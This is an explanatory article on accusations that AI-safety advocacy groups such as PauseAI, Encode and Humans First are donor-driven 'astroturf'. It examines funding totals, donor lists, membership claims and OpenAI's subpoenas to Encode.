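# "Astroturf" accusations and funding disclosure in youth and pause AI advocacy

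## The accusation and Weiss-Blatt's funding totals

Several campaign groups press governments to restrain artificial intelligence, many of them because they fear that very capable systems could cause human extinction. PauseAI calls for a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems until their makers can show that they are safe. Encode organises young people around AI policy. Both present themselves as grassroots movements. Critics reply that a handful of rich donors pays for most campaigning of this kind, and they call the groups "astroturf", after a brand of artificial grass. The best-known critic is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic and has spent several years adding up the funding behind such campaigns.

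Most of the donors in her totals have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Part of the movement came to prioritize existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and advanced AI as a likely cause. The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The Future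 of Life Institute (FLI) both campaigns and gives grants; its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Sam Bankman-Fried also gave heavily until his exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and a jury convicted him of fraud.

### What would make a group astroturf

Astroturfing means hiding the sponsor of a campaign so that it appears to come from ordinary citizens. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes it similarly, as moneyed interests concealing their part behind what looks like a grassroots campaign. Both definitions require concealment, so a foundation that pays a charity's salaries and lists the grant on its website is doing ordinary philanthropy, even if that grant is the charity's whole income.

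A shared outlook between donor and recipient doesn't prove much either. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff treat the funding of work on extreme AI risk as a small philanthropic sector that emerged in the early 2000s, with its own ideology and culture. Donors and grantees in such a sector will sound alike whether the grantees adjusted their views to get the money or the donors sought out people who already agreed with them.

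People who say "astroturf" usually mean more than a hidden sponsor, though. It helps to ask separately whether the sponsor is hidden, whether the supporters are real, and whether the donor sets the message, because the answers can differ for the same group. An organisation might publish every donor and have almost no members, or it might have thousands of sincere members who repeat a line that a funder wrote. In the strict sense, an astroturf group is one that hides its sponsor, but a group with invented supporters or a dictated message would still be misleading the legislators it lobbies.

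### Weiss-Blatt's argument

Weiss-Blatt's (2026) film review, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, is a small example of her method. The documentary places Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, midway between the pessimists and the enthusiasts. She points out that FLI gave the centre $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people who work on existential risk from AI, and concludes that Harris is not neutral. This is about the most direct evidence she offers on whether donors set the message, because part of the grant's purpose was to align what different groups were telling the public.

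Weiss-Blatt had already made her general argument in December 2024, when she described the alarm about AI extinction as "a top-down movement" funded by a few EA billionaires, chiefly Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. In her account, donors found or sustain organisations, which produce open letters, videos and draft laws that journalists and politicians then pick up. One example is the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that by her calculation drew over 90% of its funds from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 it organised a public statement that put AI in the same class of risk as pandemics and nuclear war. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, later worked with the California senator Scott Wiener on SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed.

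This is decent evidence that the money bought influence but much weaker evidence of concealment, because CAIS put its own name on the statement and its funder published the grants.

Weiss-Blatt does accuse effective altruists of concealment, but of hiding their interest in AI, not their funders. In an April 2024 article, she collected old forum posts in which prominent effective altruists advised one another to lead with global poverty in public and bring up AI later. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, wrote in 2015 that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". The posts support the claim that effective altruists once played down their interest in AI when recruiting. That claim is harder to apply to PauseAI, whose name states its demand.

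Weiss-Blatt also allows exceptions. In December 2025 she described Stop AI, a small Bay Area group whose members blockaded OpenAI's doors, as a loosely organised grassroots group of volunteers without the billionaire funding she finds elsewhere. She was not sympathetic to the group, and her article was about a co-founder whose threats had led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices. So even on her account, "top-down" describes the field in general and may not fit a particular group.

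### From half a billion to $2.879 billion

Weiss-Blatt published her first total in December 2023, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. She estimated that EA funding for work on AI existential risk had come to half a billion dollars since 2014, mostly from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from SFF, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, another EA grantmaker. Her data came from the funders' websites and from public compilations such as OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. She excluded funding for nearer-term problems such as privacy, fairness, disinformation and the labour market.

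That choice of sources matters for the first of the three questions. If someone can add up a donor's spending from the donor's own web pages, the donor has disclosed those grants. The half billion was therefore disclosed, though there could still be hidden money beyond it.

The next increase came from a single donation of Shiba Inu tokens, a cryptocurrency, which FLI had converted into $665 million. Neither the half-billion estimate nor a later one of $883 million had included it. In a post on X, reproduced in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt added the FLI money, which raised the two estimates to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. By December 2024 Weiss-Blatt was using $1.6 billion. The correction was fair, and it shows that public data can miss very large sums. But $665 million is what FLI received, and anyone asking who pays for protests needs to know how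 much of it FLI had passed on or spent by then.

When the figure reached a wider public, Roytburg (2025) reported it in the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* as "more than $1 billion". This was less precise and lower than the number Weiss-Blatt had published eleven months earlier.

Her total of October 2026 is $2.879 billion, and it breaks down by funder as follows.

| Funder | Amount | Share of total |
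|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $2,034m | 70.7% |
| FLI and its affiliates | $486.2m | 16.9% |
| SFF | $216m | 7.5% |
| Macroscopic | $112.4m | 3.9% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $30m | 1.0% |

Weiss-Blatt has been right since 2023 that the field's funding is concentrated, and none of the usual replies to her refutes this. One funder provides 70% of the money, and the top three provide about 95%. If Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds about AI, it would affect the whole field within a year or two.

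It is harder to say what the $2.879 billion measures, because Weiss-Blatt adds together past grants, transfers between affiliated bodies, and projected commitments, which are sums a funder has said it will give or seems likely to give. Including transfers can count the same money twice. If an institute moves $10 million to a sister foundation, which then grants it to a campaign, counting both steps gives $20 million, though the campaign received only $10 million. Weiss-Blatt sets aside a further $868.4 million as uncertain or overlapping. Including it would raise the total by 30%, to about $3.75 billion. Because one decision about what to count makes that much difference, the $2.879 billion is best read as an approximate figure.

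The differences between the totals also don't show how much funding grew. The list of funders has changed. FTX's Future Fund was listed in 2023 but not in 2026, and the list now includes Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, although Schmidt is not usually counted as an effective altruist. The FLI figure fell from $665 million for the institute alone to $486.2 million for the institute and its affiliates, so Weiss-Blatt must be counting something different there. The Open Philanthropy figure was about $780 million in December 2024, including two grant categories for global catastrophic risks in general, and has since grown by a factor of 2.6. Some of that growth is surely new grants, but the figure mixes grants with commitments, so it is impossible to say how much.

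The total also covers far more than campaigning. Coefficient Giving funds technical research on how to keep AI systems under control. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes one such grant, $36 million to the research nonprofit Redwood Research. That grant is larger than the entire Schmidt line.

Other estimates are much higher. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, put the total at $5.9 billion over six years, which the Washington Examiner says includes left-of-centre political causes and lobbying. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a later report from the same group, warns of tens of billions that will arrive once the co-founders of an AI company sell shares and honour pledges to give away 80% of their wealth. That may well happen, and Stan also expects two stock market listings to bring in up to $40 billion a year for AI safety. But money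 from future share sales cannot have paid for protests that have already taken place.

### Sacks and the claim that distrust is manufactured

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, drew a stronger conclusion from Weiss-Blatt's research than she had. He argued in a post on X that Americans' distrust of AI is not organic, and that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had produced it by funding propaganda. According to Roytburg, he cited Weiss-Blatt's map of the funding and a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

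The poll doesn't show that donors caused the gap between Chinese and American opinion. The two countries differ in their press, labour markets, recent experience of economic growth and how freely people answer pollsters, and any of these could produce a gap of that size. To show that donors caused it, Sacks would need evidence such as a change in American opinion that followed the money, or a difference between Americans who had seen the campaigns and those who hadn't, but he offered neither.

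Open Philanthropy replied through a spokesperson that it sees enormous potential in AI as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. The statement doesn't dispute the sums. Matthew Adelstein, a college student with a popular blog on EA, answered more directly. He told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. He added that hundreds of separate entities on a map may use similar language without coordinating, and that a risk doesn't become unreal because some wealthy people believe in it. The last point is correct, but it doesn't answer the astroturf charge, because a campaign can be right about the danger and still misdescribe who is behind it.

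The charge spread widely in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on AI safety groups that recruit online influencers, and noted that Sacks, by then out of his White House post and running an AI super PAC of his own, still blamed the "complex" for consumers' bad opinion of AI. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may spend without limit on elections but must name its donors.) In July the target became conservatives who oppose data centres, behind whom Curtis (2026), in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, saw the left. By September it was something like a government line. Nolan and Forlini quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and a Pentagon under secretary who called its ideology dangerous. The suspicion was not confined to the right, either: in October Josh Marshall,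 the founder of a liberal news site, published Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*

Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and they observe that anti-AI feeling seems to have risen since the administration began attacking EA. Democratic-leaning donors would be an unlikely explanation for this worry, because it is about equally common in both parties. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Transformer covers AI policy and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

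Another obvious rival cause was the resignation in early September of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, in a post that spread across the internet. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people learning for the first time that leading AI researchers put odds of 10%, 20% or more on catastrophe. Sacks's defenders could reasonably answer that many such researchers came to the AI companies through EA, and Nolan and Forlini do say that its adherents have gravitated there. But that answer describes ideas spreading through people's careers, which is very different from paid propaganda.

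Weiss-Blatt herself supplied evidence that is awkward for Sacks. In spring 2026 she devoted an issue of her newsletter to a study of which AI harms move people to act. Reletter's *AI PANIC* page, an index of the newsletter, lists the issue under her headline, "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". Other research has similar findings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, with jobs and children the strongest. An experiment with over 10,000 participants, summarised in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, found that stories of future catastrophe raise concern, but less than present harms such as job loss and bias.

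If years of extinction warnings failed to resonate, they can hardly have manufactured the public's distrust. This is a bigger problem for Sacks than for Weiss-Blatt. Her argument has mostly been about access to journalists and legislators, which money can buy without persuading the public. She also writes that campaigners are now shifting their message, and a donor could in principle fund warnings about children and jobs as readily as warnings about extinction. Sacks's argument requires extinction warnings to have persuaded ordinary people, but they were the least effective message in these tests. The tests predate the alarm of September 2026, so extinction warnings may have become more effective since then.

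A proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek grants, concedes that there are no mass demonstrations over AI and "little grassroots pressure on policymakers". Although applicants have a motive to describe a gap they are asking for money to fill, this is close to what Weiss-Blatt has been saying about the lack of grassroots support.

### Humans First

The group that drew the accusation most often in 2026 was Humans First. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls it a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists built to sell AI regulation to conservatives. It is undisputed that two people from CAIS incorporated the group in January 2026 and that CAIS gave it a start-up loan. It launched in March as a nonpartisan movement and in April became a conservative one under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Kremer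 told the Washington Examiner that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and had separated from CAIS before she joined. She told Transformer that the loan was still unpaid but would not give its size, and the group didn't answer a question about other funders. The critics therefore have a point about the sponsor, but their case is much weaker on the supporters. Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people protesting against a local data centre in smoke and heavy rain outside a municipal building in New Jersey, and those who spoke to the reporter knew little about Humans First beyond its name. It is less clear whether CAIS sets the group's message. In May Kremer joined more than 60 Trump allies in asking the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release (Axios, *Scoop: 60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026), a demand many AI safety groups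 would recognise. The bus tour described in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'* (Parks, 2026) looks more like Kremer's own politics. Neither main account comes from a disinterested party. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient, and The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, advises Innovation Council Action, which Transformer places among the opponents of AI regulation.

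### From the field to a single group

The funding total for the whole field is also little help with a particular case such as Humans First. Coefficient Giving had given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024. CAIS then lent an unknown amount to Humans First, and some residents of Union County, New Jersey, stood in the rain under the group's banner for reasons unrelated to the funding or the loan. A total for the field could include all of the Coefficient money and would be the same whether the loan was $5,000 or $5 million.

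The $2.879 billion total, sorted by funder, is good evidence about the field as a whole. It shows that work on AI risk depends on very few people, who could defund a line of research or advocacy if they lost interest, and that a legislator who hears from ten AI safety organisations may be hearing from one donor's grantees. It is also a reason to suspect that any given group has some of this money, directly or through an intermediary. But it doesn't show whether PauseAI is funded mainly by grants or by small donations, or who attends its demonstrations unpaid. Answering those questions requires the group's own accounts, a count of its active members, and the terms on which its donors gave.

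## PauseAI: its donors and its members

PauseAI publishes much of this information, but several organisations use the name and their funding is easy to confuse. Joep Meindertsma started the original group in 2023 with a server on the chat platform Discord. Only a handful of people came to the first protest that May, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a June 2026 funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes. Volunteers, most with no organising experience, then started groups in their own countries. In February 2024 the group became a Dutch foundation, PauseAI Global, and Fournes is now its chief executive.

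PauseAI UK was a division of PauseAI Global until 2026. Miller's *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) puts the British group's costs at about £100,000 a year, all paid by Global, which could fund the group only until the end of June. PauseAI UK now has to raise its own money, and Miller, its director, accepts donors who wish to stay anonymous. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded and runs, is fully independent and works with the others only informally. Adding the UK group's past spending to Global's would therefore count the same money twice, and the American group's income belongs in neither total.

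### Who pays PauseAI Global

PauseAI's donation page links to a list of donors and the amounts they gave. On 2 December 2025, the list totaled about €715,000.

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | €422,961 | 59% |
| Greg Colbourn, a private donor | about €95,000 | 13% |
| Conjointly, a market research company | €83,000 | 12% |
| Lightspeed Grants, a fast grant programme | €46,000 | 6% |
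| SFF | €9,500 | 1% |
| All others | about €58,500 | 8% |

The sponsor is therefore not hidden. Weiss-Blatt is right that donors on her list provide most of PauseAI Global's funding, since FLI and SFF together gave 60% of it. But Coefficient Giving, which accounts for about 71% of her $2.879 billion, is not a named donor. Even if all the money in the last row had come from Coefficient, its share would be 8%. The listed donations to PauseAI Global total roughly $830,000, or about 0.03% of Weiss-Blatt's figure.

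That figure is hard to reconcile with the June 2026 appeal, in which da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI has operated on less than $600,000 since 2023. The gap is at least $230,000, and any gifts after December would widen it. Unspent money could explain part of it, since PauseAI had four months of funding left in June, which comes to $100,000 at what it calls its survival budget of $300,000 a year. The rest might reflect spending above that rate, grants promised but not yet paid, or money that the $600,000 leaves out for some other reason. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but the foundation's first accounts should, because they cover February 2024 to the end of 2025 and would separate income from spending. In PauseAI's *Legal Information*, the foundation commits to publishing an annual report within six months of the end of that period.

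A donor list on a website also reaches fewer people than a campaign does. The June appeal emphasises how little money PauseAI has had but doesn't mention that FLI supplied most of it. In the comments, a reader observed that an FLI statement on superintelligence had drawn far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Someone on PauseAI's side replied that FLI has much greater resources and had spent $17 million in 2024. The reply didn't mention that FLI was also PauseAI's main funder, though it would have been natural to do so there. The omission isn't astroturfing, since the list was public, but a reader who saw only that exchange would have thought the two organisations were unconnected.

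### FLI's own donors

Vitalik Buterin is the largest donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose *Finances* page describes his 2021 contribution as unconditional. Part of that contribution serves as an endowment. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants. It did little fundraising that year and used endowment funds to cover the gap between its income and spending. FLI has received more than 1,800 donations, including early money from Elon Musk, and it refuses money from governments, big technology companies and AI companies.

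FLI says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Jaan Tallinn, another donor, does take part in them as one of five directors, and FLI says that no other donor, past or present, influences its positions. The claim about Buterin is fairly easy to believe, because he has already given the money unconditionally and has little leverage left. Tallinn plainly has influence, but he has also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, which a pause would presumably hurt, so PauseAI's demand is a poor cover for his commercial interests.

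FLI's statement is about who influences FLI, but for PauseAI the more important question is how much influence FLI has over the groups it funds. The imbalance is large. Everything FLI had given PauseAI Global by December 2025 amounts to less than 2% of what FLI granted to charities in 2025 alone. FLI could stop this funding with little effect on its own finances, but PauseAI could not easily absorb the loss. Da Rui and Fournes want to hire a fundraising director so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing".

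### PauseAI US and Open Philanthropy

Elmore's first supporters were mostly individuals. In her appeal *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she recalls gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from donors connected with Giving What We Can, the EA pledge organisation, and a Lightspeed grant. The money let her leave her job and organise full-time. SFF had made several smaller grants to PauseAI US, but gave it nothing in its main round in late 2024, and the group had only enough money to last until the end of the year. A supporter then gave it one bitcoin, worth about $90,000, and promised PauseAI Global a similar sum. The supporter was probably Colbourn, whose gifts on PauseAI Global's list are about that size.

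The bitcoin went through Manifund, then the group's fiscal sponsor (a charity that receives donations for a group still waiting for its own tax status). Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile drawn from US tax filings, therefore shows a single funder, Manifund's parent charity, with $100,000. The filing alone does not identify the original donors. Elmore had also applied to set up a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may do political work without publicly naming its donors.

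The Future of Life Institute also funds PauseAI US. Its *PauseAI US* (2026) records a grant of $200,000, 45% of the $440,000 that Elmore expected to spend in 2026 on a staff of three and their programmes. Elmore also lists SFF as a funder, and says the group's income is more varied than that of most EA charities, which she believes depend on Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund.

In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, from around the end of 2025, Elmore alleges that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, either as a policy or as a cause for advocacy. She believes its real motive was to protect Anthropic, and accuses it of lying to her. The essay includes no documents to support this, and a commenter pointed out that a funder that declines a project may firmly oppose it or may think it falls just short of the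 standard. The motive is therefore unproven. The refusal itself is more believable, because Coefficient is not among the named donors on PauseAI Global's list. The refusal also counts against the idea that EA's biggest funder built the pause movement. Elmore had organised for EA for a decade and now says that PauseAI is not an EA organisation, although FLI, SFF and Giving What We Can donors helped to pay for it.

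A different complaint about disclosure appeared in the comments on the June appeal, which mentions PauseAI US in one line, as a separate entity with different leaders and a different approach. One commenter replied that nobody could judge PauseAI Global without knowing how closely the two had developed together, and recommended "greater candor and proactive disclosure while seeking funding". The commenter has a long-running quarrel with Elmore over her attacks on social media, and the complaint concerns the groups' history more than their donors. The request is still reasonable, because the two organisations share a name and therefore a reputation, and PauseAI US's development director approached a possible donor in the same comment thread. A PauseAI representative answered that Fournes would respond after his leave.

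### The members

PauseAI responds to the charge of astroturfing by pointing to its members. Da Rui and Fournes report that it has national groups in more than 15 countries and that about 200 people a month apply to volunteer. The foundation's board is unpaid, and Fournes spent two years building the French group full-time without a salary. Volunteers who commented on the appeal include an Australian maths teacher who lobbies politicians and a software developer who quit work in 2026 to volunteer.

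PauseAI pays some volunteers stipends of €175 a month, and sought €21,000 to support at least ten of them throughout 2026. The stipends are too small to be a reason to take up political organising, so they don't make the recipients hired activists. Since December 2025 a small paid executive team has replaced a leadership group of around twenty people. "Unpaid volunteers" is therefore a fair description of most of the movement, but no longer of those who run it day to day.

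PauseAI has far fewer active supporters than its headline figures suggest. It has counted more than 2,000 members on its Discord server but just over 100 volunteers. It couldn't measure participation until it introduced Activoice, a tool that lets supporters send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. The first international campaign produced thousands of emails, but emails that are so quick to send are weak evidence of commitment. The French group's hundred or more paying members are better evidence, because a sham campaign would normally have to pay its supporters.

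The largest event was the London march of February 2026, which went past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. It drew about 300 people by a rough estimate, though Pull the Plug, the group that organised it with PauseAI, put the crowd at 500. Pull the Plug is concerned with AI's present harms. Miller describes the two groups as equally represented, which would mean 150 marchers each if the total was 300, but thinks this understates PauseAI's share because many people came for both. Miller also said that about 20 PauseAI UK volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and perhaps 100 would turn up fairly reliably.

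Those figures are modest for a group that hopes one day to bring a million people to Westminster, but a small movement can still be a real one. They are believable, partly because they are so unflattering. The year before, PauseAI UK's biggest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. Miller adds that turnout always depends on how much work goes into organising, and blames one poorly attended protest on having been too busy to prepare it. Global's donors paid for the UK staff, so their money probably did make the crowds bigger. That doesn't make the marchers less sincere, any more than it does when a trade union employs organisers.

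A more revealing test is what would remain of PauseAI if the grants stopped. According to the June appeal, PauseAI Global had enough money to last until October 2026, and a new donation then added about two months. If the money runs out, it plans to return to being run by volunteers, and a director of PauseAI Australia wrote that the chapter would carry on without Global's money. These forecasts come from people with a stake in the answer, but a campaign that existed only because a sponsor paid for it could not plausibly make them.

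### Who sets the message

Even with real members, PauseAI may not be independent of FLI, because its leaders could avoid positions that would upset the donor that provides most of its income.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a pause first, in its open letter of March 2023. Holly Elmore writes on her FLI profile page that after "the Pause letter" she saw an approach nobody was trying. FLI's summary of its $200,000 grant includes the slogan "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." A critic could fairly cite this alongside FLI's payment to the Center for Humane Technology for "messaging cohesion".

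However, Elmore was already making the same argument in her November 2024 appeal, a year and a half before FLI published the grant. It seems more likely that FLI chose a group that agreed with it than that it supplied the group's argument. It is harder to know what the group would do if it came to disagree with FLI, since the two agreed throughout those 18 months.

The evidence of control by PauseAI's own leaders is better. Each national group signs a common charter and uses the name under a licence that PauseAI Global can revoke, and important press requests are referred to Global's communications director. Da Rui and Fournes defend this as protection against the movement drifting into general hostility to AI. They have some reason to worry, since a PauseAI Australia volunteer estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances.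 The volunteer also described steering conversations with politicians back to extinction.

Accounts of the London march differ on where its demand for a pause came from. Da Rui and Fournes wrote in their appeal that people who had come because of AI's current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at a closing assembly. An attendee who supports PauseAI's work replied that this did not happen. By the attendee's account, people at tables of about eight listed their worries, and the organising groups had agreed on the demand before the march began. If the attendee is right, the appeal presented the organisers' decision as the crowd's spontaneous conclusion. That would be a minor example of the kind of misdescription "astroturf" refers to, and it would have nothing to do with donors.

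The same attendee complained that PauseAI's speaker at the march never mentioned existential risk. PauseAI's recent campaign on jobs likewise uses employment, in da Rui and Fournes's words, as "an accessible entry point" to a conversation about catastrophe. This resembles the old EA recruiting habit that Weiss-Blatt documented, but PauseAI is more open about it, because it explains the strategy in public and campaigns under a name that makes its demand clear.

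### Whether grassroots groups lack money

Many organisers think the bigger problem is how little the big donors give them. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the AI safety field and could put more money to use within weeks. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control. The groups wrote most of the article's summaries themselves, and nobody has independently checked them.

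The comparison is largely sound for PauseAI. A single Coefficient grant to Redwood Research, of $36 million, is more than 40 times the total on PauseAI Global's list. Whether that makes PauseAI underfunded depends on what its protests and lobbying achieve, and donors may have judged research a better use of the money. One prospective donor commented on the June appeal that PauseAI Global's strategy was close to the best available, but that they had held back because the group doesn't operate in the United States or China, where companies build the most advanced systems.

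The low spending is some evidence against the astroturf charge, since a few billionaires trying to manufacture a popular movement against AI would probably have spent more on its protests. But a group with few willing funders would also find it hard to refuse the one that pays 59% of its bills. Da Rui and Fournes are asking for at least $300,000 a year just to keep PauseAI Global running.

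## Encode: a youth group and OpenAI's questions about its money

Encode has raised money more easily than PauseAI, partly from the same donors. FLI and SFF published grants to Encode worth $766,000 in 2025. That is more than they had given PauseAI Global in total, according to PauseAI Global's own list from that December. Encode's finances have also drawn hostile attention, first from OpenAI's lawyers and then from a student newspaper.

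### From student network to policy staff

Sneha Revanur started the group, then called Encode Justice, in July 2020, when she was a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose, California. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'*, she had joined an ultimately successful campaign against a state plan to use an algorithm in setting bail. Critics thought the algorithm was racially biased, and Encode Justice first worked on similar problems, such as surveillance and facial recognition.

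Encode's members did ordinary volunteer work. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, an unsympathetic profile on a conservative watchdog site, describes weekend phone banks, a student week of action against facial recognition in schools, and workshops that had reached more than 15,000 students by April 2023. It puts the membership at over 600 in October 2023. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Sneha Revanur, "the Greta Thunberg of AI"* (2024) gives 900 members in 30 countries. By late 2024 Encode called itself the world's first and largest youth movement for responsible AI, "powered by 1,300 young people across every inhabited continent". These counts presumably all come from Encode, which doesn't explain in its press releases what a young person had to do to be counted.

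Encode evidently changed how it described itself to suit the audience. The line about 1,300 young people appeared in releases on sexual deepfakes and on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. In a release about AI and nuclear weapons from the same few months, Encode didn't mention young people and described itself as working extensively with the defence and intelligence community. Both descriptions could be accurate.

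By 2025 Encode's professional staff mattered much more than its volunteers. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reported in October that Encode had three full-time employees, not counting Revanur, who was still at college. In a podcast interview with Qureshi (2026), Revanur said that the group began as a network of unpaid students but found it hard to turn their energy into results. It switched to uniting people who already had a stake in AI policy, including conservative family groups, bereaved mothers and Hollywood actors. Encode's home page now lists "a small advocacy team" of ten. According to Encode's staff biographies, two of them came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and another was the lead legislative staffer on SB 53, a California AI transparency law that Encode sponsored.

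Having three employees is compatible with having 1,300 members, because a volunteer movement should have far more members than staff. The claim that Encode is "powered by" those members is weaker. Accounts of the volunteers' work mention phone banks, teaching and writing, but no votes on policy or elections of leaders, and Revanur credits the coalition with the recent victories. The young members were probably real, but they seem to have had little to do with Encode's success in passing SB 53 in September 2025. It would be a mistake to treat the group's lobbying that year as the voice of 1,300 teenagers and students.

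### Who pays Encode

Encode's *Donate* page names seven institutional funders: FLI, SFF, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the Archewell Foundation, the We Are Family Foundation and America's Promise Alliance. The page includes no amounts and no statement that the list is complete. Some amounts appear in the donors' own records.

| Funder | Year published | Amount |
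|---|---|---|
| Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund | 2023 | not given |
| SFF | 2024 | $50,000 |
| FLI | 2025 | $250,000 |
| Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund | 2025 | $50,000 to $125,000 |
| SFF | 2025 | $516,000 |

The FLI figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025), which describes the grant as general support. The earlier SFF grant, listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), went through another charity, the March On Foundation. The larger SFF grant is in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which also explains how it was chosen. Panels of outside evaluators recommend the grants, and Tallinn, the publicly named donor, can adjust the final amounts. A panel of three, one of them anonymous, recommended $504,000 of Encode's $516,000.

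Support from Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, is harder to confirm. InfluenceWatch calls it Encode's main early funder and The Hindu also names it as a supporter, but Encode's current list leaves it out. Omidyar Network's list of current grants up to March 2024 doesn't show a direct grant to Encode either, so the size and date of any direct grant remain unknown. Omidyar Network did help fund the Youth Power Fund, whose first grantees included Encode Justice, according to Hopelab's *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million* (2023). It renewed its support for the fund in 2025.

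Encode has a "strict policy" against money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. Some corporate money has probably reached it indirectly through a grant from the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, though not much, since the grant was at most $125,000. The fund's *RT Youth Power Fund Selects New Cohort of Youth Leaders* (2025) lists the social media company Pinterest among its twelve backers. Encode also accepts donations from rank-and-file employees of all the frontier AI companies without naming the donors, which is a bigger gap in the policy. Such employees often own shares in their companies, and some are now very rich.

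As with PauseAI, FLI and SFF seem to have funded Encode when it was already moving towards their concern with catastrophic risk. In spring 2023, before either had a grant to Encode on record, Revanur helped to draft an open letter that acknowledged a tension between AI's present harms and its longer-term risks, according to The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur '26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*. Encode then co-sponsored SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. But SFF's support grew tenfold in the year after the veto, and a group that has relied on such grants to hire staff would find it hard to change direction.

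### What OpenAI demanded

OpenAI suspected that a different billionaire, Elon Musk, was behind Encode. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and invested $38 million in its first years, was suing the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. Encode had filed an amicus brief (a submission by an outsider to a case) supporting some of his arguments. According to Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025), OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in August 2025. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas in the case.

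The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know "who is really funding them" and whether the backers held stakes in its competitors. The article also shows how thin the evidence could be. OpenAI had suspected a link between Musk and another group, CANI, because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the house had named the company after the street.

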